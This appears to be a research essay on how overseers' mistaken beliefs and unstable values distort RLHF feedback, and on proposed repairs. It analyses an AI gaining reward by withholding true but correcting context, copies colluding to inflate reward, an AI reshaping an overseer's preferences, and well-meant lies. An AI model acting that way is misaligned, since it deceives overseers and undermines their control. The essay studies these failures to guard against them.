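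RLHF raters can read an AI's answer before scoring it, so they can score it by this formula. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this isn't enough when the AI knows something else that would change the rater's mind. In their example, a rater states the probability of an event, and the rater's utility is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The rater starts at 10%. A true claim moves them to 40%, but the same claim with further context would move them only to 20%.

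The paper compares the gains if the event happens, which are ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for the claim alone and ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for claim and context. The rater doesn't know whether it will happen, so they have to average over both possibilities. By their own estimate, the claim alone is worth:

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. The table also shows what each disclosure is worth to someone who knows both facts and therefore uses 20%.

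| What the AI reveals | Rater's probability | Value by the rater's own estimate | Value judged with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 40% | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Claim and context | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An AI trained on the rater's own estimate gets about seven times as much reward by leaving out the context, even though the claim alone makes the rater's forecast worse than it was at the start. This can happen even if everything the AI says is true, and the rater makes no mistake in updating on what they have heard.

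The rater might become suspicious of the AI's silence. In the paper's full set of probabilities, the context is twice as likely to strengthen the claim as to weaken it, and if it strengthens the claim, the rater moves to 50%. Revealing it would give the AI a reward of 0.51, so an AI that maximises its reward would always reveal favourable context. A rater who knew that the AI had the context could therefore infer from its silence that the context was unfavourable, and move straight to 20%. But this defence only works if the rater knows what information the AI has, and raters who need help judging an AI's answers will often not know that.

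### The recursive inspection protocol

One response is to let other people or systems sell the missing context. Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it without seeing it, and once they've seen it, they don't need to pay. In an earlier system, the Information Bazaar, a language model reads each offer for the buyer and passes on only what it decides to buy. But like the rater, this model sees the claim and may lack the context.

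Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection protocol treats the decision to buy information as another decision that information could improve:

1. The overseer posts a decision, and sellers offer information that might help, each at a price.
2. A language model reads the offers for the overseer. Before choosing, it posts its own question about which ones to buy, and sellers offer information about that.
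3. Another model reads both sets of offers and can post a question in turn, down to a fixed depth.
4. The deepest model buys first. Its purchases go to every level above it, and finally the overseer decides using everything the models have bought.

Suppose the claim in the example costs 0.1 nats. In the Information Bazaar's model, the buyer would buy it because it looks worth 0.31 nats. In the recursive version, another seller can offer the context. The claim and context together look worth only 0.04 nats, so the claim is no longer worth buying.

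Each purchased fact has to remain available at all later steps. The paper gives the example of someone choosing between raw legumes, which are toxic, rice, which is somewhat unhealthy, and boiled legumes, which are best. Sellers first offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Another seller then offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the model used this fact only to choose between the earlier offers and then discarded it, the person wouldn't know that boiling helps. The best the model could do would be to warn them off legumes altogether, and they would eat rice. If they still have the fact when they make the final decision, they boil the legumes.

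Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before the sellers' offers are known, the protocol's expected utility is at least as high as that of any other protocol in which offers to improve a decision can be used only if a model has bought them. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best result in hindsight, since making the same choice without buying any information would always have been cheaper.

It also assumes that every buyer is a perfect Bayesian with the overseer's utilities. The paper presents a working server on which language models do the buying, but it doesn't test how well they represent the person they buy for. If a model underestimated how much the overseer disliked side effects, it might judge that a warning about them wasn't worth the price, and the overseer would never see it.

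### Rewarding AI systems for context

The market suits sellers who already have the information and can retrieve it easily. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead propose a "marginal value mechanism" for training an AI, which has to generate its information. Several copies of the same AI take turns. The first gives the overseer some information, and each later copy may add more. After each turn, the overseer notes what they would now choose. When no copy expects to gain by adding anything, the overseer uses everything they have heard to estimate how much each contribution improved their choice, and that estimate is the copy's reward.

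In the forecasting example, suppose giving information carries no penalty and there is nothing to add beyond the context. If the first copy gives only the claim, it earns −0.05, because a second copy can earn 0.09 by supplying the context. The first copy does better by giving both facts at once, which earns it 0.04. The number of turns must have no fixed limit, because a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total reward.

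In equilibrium, only the first copy contributes anything. It chooses the information the overseer will value most, out of all the information that no later copy could profitably challenge.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that the mechanism has a shortfall. For example, an overseer might at first favour the worse of two options. A low-cost fact shows that the other option is better, a second low-cost fact seems to refute the first, and a third fact, which costs 100, refutes the second. Everything the AI knows supports the first fact. But if one copy of the AI revealed it, another copy would reply with the second, and using the third to defend the first would cost more than it earned. The first copy therefore reveals nothing, and the overseer chooses the option worth 0 instead of the one worth 1.

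Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that such losses never exceed the cost of defending the correct information. In this example, the limit would be 100, although the overseer loses only 1. This guarantee would be weakest where the truth is expensive to explain, which is where overseers most need help.

The framework fixes the overseer's utilities, so it can't represent exposure, which can still affect real overseers. Suppose an AI gives the alarming presentation that lowers plan A's score to 4.5, and the overseer switches to plan B. By their new values, the presentation improved their choice by 1.5, so the AI gets a reward. By their old values, with the same 5% estimate, it made their choice worse by 2.5. The developer could avoid rewarding the AI for changing the overseer's values by recording the overseer's utilities in advance and using those to calculate every reward.

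### What if this belief were false?

More simply, the developer can ask the overseer what they would approve of if they were better informed. If the overseer approved plan A after reading a report of a safety check, the developer can ask what they would prefer if the check had never taken place. The overseer can answer without being persuaded that the report is false.

If the overseer would switch to plan B, they approved of plan A because of the report. If they would keep plan A even at a 30% risk, its score at that risk must be above 6. Success is worth 10, so if u is the side effect's utility, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × u must be more than 6, which puts u above −3.33. The overseer then minds accidents less than the developer assumed, and better facts would not change their approval.

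The question should say what replaces the false belief. An overseer who hears only that the check never happened may guess a 12% risk and still choose plan A, although the true risk is 30%. Learning that a belief is false can also be evidence about other things. If the AI invented the report, the overseer has reason to distrust everything else the AI says about the plan, so a refusal may have little to do with fragile surroundings. The developer could separate these effects by asking once about an honest mistake in the report and once about a lie. The method also relies on people predicting their own reactions, so experiments that give people correct facts matter here.

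*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this question and accepts that asking it is a real improvement on ordinary feedback. But it objects that the person's existing beliefs may distort their answer, and that the method still makes accuracy depend on what people prefer. People say they want accurate answers but tend to reward answers that feel right. The paper therefore treats factual accuracy as a requirement that preferences can't override. Developers would measure it by how well an AI's predictions and stated confidence match reality.

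This fits belief substitution, in which the overseer has authority over the utilities but not the probabilities. The answer to the counterfactual question then needs to establish only what the overseer would want if something were true, not whether it is true. *Position* recommends research on systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences. However, accuracy scores don't determine which facts a briefing should include, and the forecasting example shows how much a true but incomplete answer can mislead.

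*Position* also requires honesty and lawfulness, which can conflict with the overseer's values as well as with their errors. For example, it disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition," a 2004 proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would collectively want if people knew more and thought faster. An AI following that rule might conclude that informed people would endorse some well-meant lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's prospects so that patients keep taking it, and so tell those lies. *Position* forbids them whatever an informed person would want. Many overseers will welcome that protection, especially since the AI would otherwise be the one deciding what they would endorse. But if an overseer would still approve of a well-meant lie after learning all the facts, the ban overrides their values rather than correcting an error.

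### AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

Asking what a better-informed overseer would approve of assumes that the overseer's values are settled. But an AI that interacts with the overseer for months may change those values. Kanwal and Tran describe work by Carroll and colleagues, who model this by making a person's reward function part of the situation that the AI's actions can change. The AI can then get a high reward either by producing results the person already wants or by changing what the person wants.

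The overseer in the earlier example knew the true 30% risk but heard about side effects so often that they came to seem ordinary. Suppose an AI could cause this change with months of accurate messages and then carry out plan A, or skip the messages and carry out plan B. Plan A is worth 1 by the overseer's original values and 6.7 by the later ones, while plan B is worth 6 by both. The AI will send the messages if it serves the later values, but not if it serves the original ones.

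According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods already make this choice implicitly. Learning from demonstrations favours people's early preferences, RLHF favours their evaluations after the interaction, and recommender systems favour what they want at the moment.

Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that would allow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. If doing nothing means keeping plan B, this rule forbids the messages, since plan A is worth only 1 by the original values. But it also forbids a policy worth 9 by one set of values and 5 by the other. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so an AI that followed it would often do nothing. The rule would also work poorly for education, which people value partly because it changes what they care about.

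Kanwal and Tran would allow influence within limits. Under one of their constraints, "epistemic integrity", an AI must not act in ways that are expected to increase the factual error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. They don't apply this to moral disagreement, and they advise caution where the evidence is uncertain. The messages about side effects would satisfy the constraint, because the overseer's beliefs are accurate throughout.

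Another of their constraints is that the person would endorse what happened when they look back on it. The messages could meet this constraint too, since the overseer's later values favour plan A. The constraint most likely to rule them out is "bounded influence", which limits how far and how fast the person's preferences may diverge from what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention or, for education, a human tutor.

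Kanwal and Tran sketch the framework without saying how to measure a change in preferences or how large a change to allow, and they report no experiments. They also concede that not intervening is a poor baseline for someone whose present preferences come from addiction or discrimination. A developer would have to decide which changes count as improvements, and couldn't do that just by learning more facts about plan A.

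## Are people's factual beliefs and values separate enough for this to work?

All four repairs assume that an overseer's beliefs can change while their values stay the same, and that their judgment will change accordingly. In the running example, learning plan A's true risk should turn the overseer against it. But real people might accept the new figure and still approve, doubt it because they like the plan, or have no settled view of how bad the side effect would be. Most evidence on these possibilities comes from surveys about politics, where people have loyalties they are unlikely to feel towards a chatbot's shopping advice. The surveys may therefore overstate the problem for routine ratings.

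### Corrected beliefs and unchanged judgments

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* reports two experiments that Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Donald Trump had described a country with rising crime in his convention speech. For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,203 people through the polling company Morning Consult and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read an article about either birdwatching or Trump's claims. Some versions of the Trump article added FBI figures showing a long-term fall in violent crime. Some of these also included a denial from Trump's campaign chairman, with or without his suggestion that the FBI was untrustworthy.

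The table compares Trump supporters who read a correction with those who read his claims without one. Both measures use five-point scales, and each cell lists the Morning Consult result first and the Mechanical Turk result second.

| Added to the article | Belief that crime had risen | Favourability towards Trump |
|---|---|---|
| FBI figures | −0.86, −0.97 | −0.10, −0.21 |
| Figures and denial | −0.55, −0.67 | 0.01, −0.19 |
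| Figures, denial and attack on the FBI | −0.52, −0.59 | −0.06, −0.17 |

All the changes in belief are statistically significant, but none of the changes in favourability are. When the article gave only the FBI figures, Trump supporters corrected their beliefs at least as much as Clinton supporters did. Trump supporters rated Trump about 2.5 points higher than Clinton supporters did. Even the largest change in favourability was small by comparison, although its margin of error includes a fall of nearly half a point.

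In the second experiment, people watched a presidential debate, and half of them then read a correction of Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. The analysis included 825 people. The correction lowered, by 0.54 points out of five, Trump supporters' belief that unemployment had risen there. Five days later, 527 people answered again. Trump's supporters were slightly less inclined to think he had won the debate, but they were as likely to vote for him as before.

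A vote for president depends on so many things that one false claim might reasonably make little difference. Corrections may have more effect on a judgment that depends more directly on the corrected fact. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) showed fact-checks of Trump's false claims about the 2020 election to a nationally representative sample. They found no evidence that this affected voting, but the fact-checks increased confidence in the integrity of the election, mostly among Democrats and Independents.

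*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years in which telling people the size of the immigrant population had little effect on their attitudes toward immigration, even though that fact might seem closely related to how many immigrants a country should admit. In an earlier study by two of the three researchers, Americans estimated that 28% of the population was foreign-born when the true figure was 12%. Sides reports in an article for Good Authority that people in one experiment lowered their estimates by six points after reading the true figure, and by 11 points if they had guessed first and then been corrected.

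The early experiments in the working paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), used a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who guessed and then read the true figure averaged 3.74, while people who only guessed averaged 3.51. In 2008 the difference went the other way, with 3.53 for people who read the figure and 3.83 for people who guessed. In two 2010 surveys combined, reading the figure moved answers 0.10 points towards restriction, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). People with the largest overestimates responded no more to the figure than anyone else.

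### Two readings of a judgment that does not move

Suppose the overseer accepts that plan A has a 30% risk and still approves it. Their approval may never have depended on the old figure of 5%. If they value the side effect at 0, for instance, they would prefer plan A to plan B at any risk below 40%, so the correction gave them no reason to change their mind. Alternatively, they may have valued the side effect at −20 and been ready to reject any risk above 13%, but found another reason to approve plan A when the correction threatened a plan they liked. They might now say that the equipment was due for replacement anyway.

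These two overseers give the same verdict, but each can make a different repair fail. Belief substitution can fail with the first, because a developer who wrongly attributes a value of −20 to them will overrule a sound approval. With the second, substitution gives the right answer as long as the developer recorded the −20 before the briefing. Informed approval fails here, because a developer who simply asks again after the briefing will get a rationalisation. Asking the overseer before and after the correction what risk they would accept helps to tell the two apart. The first would say 40% both times, while the second would raise their limit from 13% to something above 30%.

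In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2024) asked 962 Americans what percentage of Mexican immigrants received food stamps and what percentage should be allowed to. They then told a randomly chosen group that 15.15% received them. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but their support for more immigration did not detectably change (p = 0.29).

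Rovelo and colleagues looked for two kinds of replacement reason. They found no sign that people became more concerned about immigrants' cultural impact (p = 0.83). The correction lowered the percentage people would allow on food stamps by a statistically insignificant 2.8 points (p = 0.23) among everyone who had guessed too high, and by 9.8 points (p = 0.004) among the half who had overestimated most. The larger drop would fit people tightening their standard to keep their original attitude, but the researchers had not planned this split and call the analysis exploratory.

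Another, more innocent explanation is that people who think every family in need should get food stamps might answer the question about how many should be allowed to get them by estimating how many are in need. Learning that fewer immigrants receive help could lower that estimate without changing their values. A question about whether one fully described family should qualify would test values more cleanly.

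*Correcting Citizens' Misperceptions about non-Western Immigrants* (Jørgensen and Osmundsen, 2020) gave a nationally representative sample in Denmark correct figures on immigrants' welfare use, crime and numbers. People updated their beliefs, but they reinterpreted the facts selectively and kept their policy preferences. *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views* (Kustov and Landgrave, 2023) instead explained to Americans how difficult it is to immigrate legally, and support for more open policies rose. Some of the earlier failures to change people's preferences may therefore have come from correcting facts that few people based their opinions on.

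A correction should count as successful if the overseer's belief moves to the better estimate, the values they stated beforehand stay the same, and their verdict follows from the new belief and those values. A changed verdict is a poor measure of success, since an alarming presentation can change a verdict too. A successful correction may also leave the verdict unchanged, if the overseer always minded the side effect less than the developer assumed. None of these experiments fully applies this standard, because the researchers did not measure how much each fact should have mattered to each person.

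### A second belief in the way

Another belief can also stop a corrected fact from changing a judgment. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans online and gave half of them an interactive lesson on inequality. It showed people their place in the income distribution and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared. It also showed that the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, affects only the largest 0.1% of estates.

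| Opinion | Without the lesson | Effect of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |
| Trust the government | 16% | −3 points |

The lesson made people much more worried about inequality but barely changed the tax rate they preferred. Kuziemko and colleagues suspected that people who distrust the government don't expect it to spend the money well. In a follow-up experiment, they asked some people what they thought of lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. These questions lowered trust in government without significantly changing views on how much inequality there was, and support fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum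 wage. In another follow-up, they showed people what government programmes provide for a poor family, and support for most of those programmes rose.

The decomposition accounts for this pattern. If a policy would bring a benefit worth 10 but has a 10% chance of working, someone who comes to see the benefit as worth 20 will raise the policy's score by only 1. A developer who briefs an overseer on the size of a problem but not on whether the plan would solve it may wrongly conclude that the overseer doesn't care about the problem. Informed approval is more vulnerable to this mistake than belief substitution is, because belief substitution replaces every probability in the calculation, including the chance that the plan fails, provided that failure is on the list of outcomes.

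The estate tax is the exception, because respondents' judgment of it does seem to have been based on a false belief. They had greatly overestimated how many estates pay the tax, and the effect of the lesson was almost unchanged a month later. But the lesson also presented the tax as helping social mobility. When the researchers removed the emotional content and gave only the information, support rose by half instead of more than doubling. Part of the largest effect in the study may therefore have come from persuasion that went beyond the facts.

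More people dropped out during the lesson (20%) than in the group without it (9%), although those who finished had similar backgrounds in both groups. The sample was also younger and more liberal than the country as a whole.

### How better-informed people would vote

The political scientist Larry Bartels used surveys from six US presidential elections to estimate how general political knowledge affects people's votes. His statistical model related votes to how much people knew, allowed that relationship to vary with their background, and predicted how each person would have voted if fully informed. On average, a person's predicted probability of voting for a given candidate differed from the actual one by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully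 informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

These differences suggest that information matters more than the fact-checking experiments imply, but the model compares different people, not the same people before and after they learn more. Voters who know a lot about politics may care about different things than others of the same age, income and education. Suppose engineers reject plan A more often than other overseers with similar backgrounds. They may know more about fragile equipment, or they may have become engineers because they hate to see things break. A developer who used their verdicts to predict what the other overseers would say if better informed might be replacing those overseers' values with the engineers'. The developer could check by giving some of the others the engineers' facts and seeing whether their verdicts change as much as the model predicts.

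In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then fills in the questionnaire again. Opinions often change, but participants have heard moral arguments and met people unlike themselves as well as learning facts, so the process doesn't correct factual beliefs alone. The final opinions are still a reasonable version of informed approval for anyone who thinks that discussion improves values too.

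### Values that shape beliefs

People's judgments may also affect their factual beliefs. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate of immigrant numbers because it fits their dislike. Their experiments are only indirect evidence for this, since correcting the estimate can fail to change an attitude for several reasons.

Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested more directly whether values influence beliefs in *What Dilemma?* (2013). They found that the more people considered an act wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. In one experiment, people read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. The essays contained no information about the punishment's effects, but they changed what readers believed about its benefits and harms.

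Belief substitution has a problem if an overseer expresses a moral objection as a forecast. Suppose someone thinks plan A is wrong however it turns out, and reports a 30% risk when the evidence supports 5%. Their stated values are 10 if the plan goes well and −20 if it goes badly, so inserting the correct risk raises the plan's score from 1 to 8.5, and the developer approves it on their behalf. The substitution corrects a real error but also removes the only trace of the objection. A developer should therefore ask an overseer whose forecast is far from the evidence whether they would still object if the risk were as low as 5%.

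A belief model that a developer fits on one task may also fail on another. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results and asked what it showed. People who were good with numbers usually read the table correctly when it described a trial of a skin cream. When the same numbers described the effect of a gun ban on crime, people were more likely to misread them if the correct answer conflicted with their politics, and this gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Later replications have not reliably found that skill with numbers makes the bias worse, so that part of the result is doubtful.

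Even without that part, the comparison raises a problem for the method of Reddy and colleagues, which assumes that beliefs learned from one task carry over to others. A developer might learn from neutral tasks how an overseer reads evidence, then be wrong about how the overseer reads it when they care about the answer. Hindsight feedback can have the same problem when the outcome is a table of statistics, which leaves more room for interpretation than a broken machine does.

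However, values don't completely control beliefs. Trump supporters accepted the FBI figures even during an election campaign. But those who read the correction rated the article about a quarter of a point less fair, on a four-point scale, than those who read the uncorrected version. In the Morning Consult sample, they also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate. An overseer who receives many unwelcome forecasts might likewise accept each one but gradually lose trust in the forecaster. Belief substitution can continue without that trust, but the overseer may then stop accepting the verdicts.

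### Ratings without a settled value behind them

Even after correcting all of an overseer's factual beliefs, a developer might find that the overseer has no stable value to combine with them. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine different people's ratings. They cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often almost unrelated.

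Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbots' answers up to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same question more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real view but has to answer | 25 | A chatbot's greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
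| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Something went wrong in the rating task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though not yet a firm one | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 |

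The counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary feedback, because the researchers looked only at people who had contradicted themselves, and genuine preferences are usually stable. The boundaries between types are also uncertain. All 44 cases failed the same test, so the researchers had to infer each case's type from what the rater was scoring. A rater who gave a neutral reply 87 and later 54 might have constructed a new preference each time, or might have been careless once.

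To diagnose such problems during data collection, Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers:

- repeat some items in a later session, where unrelated answers suggest non-attitudes;
- ask about the same content in different words, where large differences suggest constructed preferences;
- vary the order of the options, to catch raters who pick whichever comes first;
- include several items about the same value, to see whether a rater takes a consistent position.

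Repeating even 5% of the items would provide some of this information with little extra work. But consistency tests can't detect when raters understand a word differently, if each rater uses it consistently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The tests also can't detect a stable factual error, such as an evaluator always mistaking a hovering robot hand for a grasping one, so a developer needs to test for false beliefs separately.

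Inconsistent ratings are sometimes a sign of a factual error. In PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a more technically worded request to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference. But the rater may not have understood that the second request was dangerous, in which case their values were stable and a sentence of explanation would have corrected the rating.

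Discarding inconsistent raters could also distort the values a developer collects. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters may have thought harder, but people who score almost everything near 100 also look consistent, because their scores vary little. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting raters this way would produce better reward models.

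Unstable values are a problem for all four repairs, because each eventually relies on something the overseer wants. Belief models and informed approval are especially vulnerable. Belief models infer values from exact ratings, and under informed approval the overseer may construct different preferences depending on how the facts are presented.

For a particular decision, though, the value may not need to be very stable. At a 30% risk, plan A beats plan B only if the overseer values the side effect above −3.33. Someone who says −20 one week and −10 the next is inconsistent, but both answers favour plan B. If they say −20 and then −3, plan A's score rises from 1 to 6.1 and the second answer favours plan A, so the developer can't settle the choice by improving the forecast.

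## What if the overseer cares about more than outcomes?

The decomposition scores an action only by its possible results, so it cannot represent an objection to the action itself. But people refuse to lie even when a lie would help, keep promises that have become burdensome, and think that a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. An overseer with such views can have every fact right and still reject the plan with the highest score.

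Suppose plan A does have only a 5% risk, so it scores 8.5 against plan B's 6, but the AI can carry out plan A only by falsely telling the workshop's owner that it has inspected the equipment. The overseer knows all this and chooses plan B. A developer who knows only how much the overseer values success, the side effect and plan B would wrongly attribute this choice to a factual error and approve plan A, including the lie, on the overseer's behalf.

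### Writing the act into the outcome

The usual reply is that success reached by lying is a different outcome from success reached honestly, so the overseer can value the two differently. If the lie lowers the value of every outcome by 5, success is worth 5 and the side effect is worth −25. Plan A then scores 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−25) = 3.5, less than plan B.

Philosophers call this move consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing*, by Douglas Portmore, describes it as ranking outcomes so that the ranking gives the same verdicts as a moral theory that isn't about outcomes. This is possible because an act's outcome, broadly defined, is everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself.

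A fixed penalty for each lie or broken promise doesn't capture every view. In one of Portmore's examples, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If outcomes are ranked only by the number of broken promises, Abe should break his, but many people think he should keep it. Consequentializers usually let the ranking depend on who is acting. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank his own breach as worse than two breaches by others, though a bystander needn't. An overseer might likewise rank one lie by the AI as worse than two by strangers if they regard the AI as their representative, but might just want fewer lies if they regard it as a stranger.

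Jamie Dreier argues that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart, and that the two are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Portmore goes further and holds that our reasons for preferring an act's outcome make the act right or wrong. A developer can use the method without accepting either claim. Seth Lazar, for example, consequentializes his own moral theory only so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain.

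The translation may not always be possible. Campbell Brown points to dilemmas in which every option is wrong, but a ranking normally puts at least one option at the top. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the translation fails even for Aristotelian and Kantian ethics, because the ranking either leaves out features these theories count as relevant or includes them and stops being a substantive form of consequentialism. Leaving out relevant features is the more serious failure for a developer, who needs only the right verdicts.

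*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether one should consequentialize a theory, assuming one can, as the more important question. For a developer who wants to correct an overseer's beliefs, the answer depends on the drawbacks of the longer descriptions.

### What the longer descriptions cost

If the overseer cares about more than outcomes, a forecaster who predicts a 95% chance of success must also predict whether the AI would lie, to whom, and whether the people affected have consented.

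Some of the details an overseer cares about are in the past, such as whether someone made a promise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an ordinary reward function adds up rewards for separate moments, so it can't easily represent a preference for keeping promises unless the description of each moment records any promise made earlier. A rater watching a clip of one or two seconds, as in the 2017 experiments, wouldn't know about an earlier promise. A utility function over whole histories can represent the preference, but so many such functions fit the same behaviour that the right one is even harder to identify.

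Longer descriptions can also hide the errors that the developer wants to correct. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. In one, a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so they choose the medium slice from three but the small one when only small and medium are available. In the other, someone accepts an invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people seem inconsistent, because an extra option reverses their ranking of the other two. The inconsistency disappears if the description of each outcome includes the options that were available, so that "tea when the host offers only tea" and "tea when the host also offers cocaine" count as different outcomes.

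The new description of the cake includes a rule of politeness, while the new description of the tea includes a belief about the host. The guest would want to know if the offer of cocaine was a joke. But a developer who has recorded a low utility for "tea when the host also offers cocaine" will leave it low even after learning that the offer was a joke.

The same thing can happen when the overseer approves plan A because of the mistaken 5% risk estimate. If a developer assumes that the overseer places an extra value of 7.5 on carrying out the plan for its own sake, the plan's score at the true 30% risk rises from 1 to 8.5, and the approval no longer seems to need correcting.

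Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that decision theory becomes empty if we may reinterpret consequences without limit. They also cite Dreier's point that an unusual preference can rationalise someone's choices even if the person doesn't have it. Dreier suggests asking the person whether they distinguish the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin think asking can work in simple cases like Sen's but may not for complicated gambles. It should work here, since an overseer can say whether they object to lying and whether they care about plan A for its own sake.

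Absolute rules are harder to write as utilities. If a lie has infinitely negative utility, a plan with a 1% chance of including a lie scores the same as a plan that is certain to include one. Baccelli and Mongin describe Bossert and Suzumura's alternative, which treats a rule as a filter that removes forbidden options before the person chooses. A developer could apply the overseer's rules first and substitute beliefs only when comparing the remaining plans. The overseer would still have to decide how likely a lie must be before the filter removes a plan, since an AI is seldom certain that everything it says is true.

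### Rules as values and rules as hedges

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) open *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* with a woman who refuses a can of tuna from a colleague because she eats only dolphin-free tuna. He says he has researched the brand and it is dolphin-free, but she still refuses. She may seem unreasonable, unless she has an unstated rule against gifts from colleagues or doubts his research.

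An overseer's rule can be just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI could start useful work in a workshop whose owner is away. Starting now is worth 10 if the owner would have agreed and −40 if they would have objected. Waiting to ask is worth 6. A forecaster puts the chance of an objection at 2%, so the expected value of starting now is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−40) = 9. Two overseers, Ana and Ben, nevertheless forbid the AI from acting without permission.

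Ana accepts the forecast, but thinks that using people's property without asking wrongs them even if they would have agreed. She subtracts 5 from every result for this, so starting now scores 4. Ben doesn't think it wrongs them, but he thinks forecasts like this one are overconfident. He puts the chance of an objection at 12%, which gives 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × (−40) = 4. Ana and Ben use the same rule and reach the same score, but belief substitution should leave Ana's verdict unchanged and, if the forecast is sound, reverse Ben's.

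A third overseer, Cleo, also accepts the 2% and sees nothing wrong in this one case. She supports the rule because she expects owners to stop lending their workshops if AI systems regularly act on guesses. Her reasoning resembles rule-utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it follows the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. Facts could change her mind, but only facts about the practice as a whole.

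| Question | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| If this owner would certainly have agreed, should the AI still wait? | Yes | No | Yes, if other owners might hear of it |
| What record of accurate forecasts would make you drop the rule? | None | A long one in similar cases | None on its own |
| Would you keep the rule if exceptions never made owners less willing to lend? | Yes | Yes, until he trusts the forecasts | No |

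A yes-or-no answer can miss a weaker value. If Ana subtracted only 3 for acting without permission, starting now would score 7 when the owner would certainly have agreed, and she would tell the AI not to wait, as Ben would. The developer can instead ask how low the value of waiting would have to be for the AI to start now, if the owner would certainly have agreed. Ben would say 10, and Ana, with her original values, would say 5. The difference is the value she puts on permission.

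Ben's distrust may be justified, so the developer should test the forecasts before overriding him. The test should cover the cases in which the AI would have acted. Ben's values favor starting whenever the chance of an objection is below 8%, so the AI will also start when the forecast is wrongly below 8%. Ben may also distrust his own predictions. He may have made the rule because he knows that an attractive plan will tempt him to underestimate the risks. If so, asking him to reconsider each case with better information would expose him to the temptation that the rule was meant to avoid.

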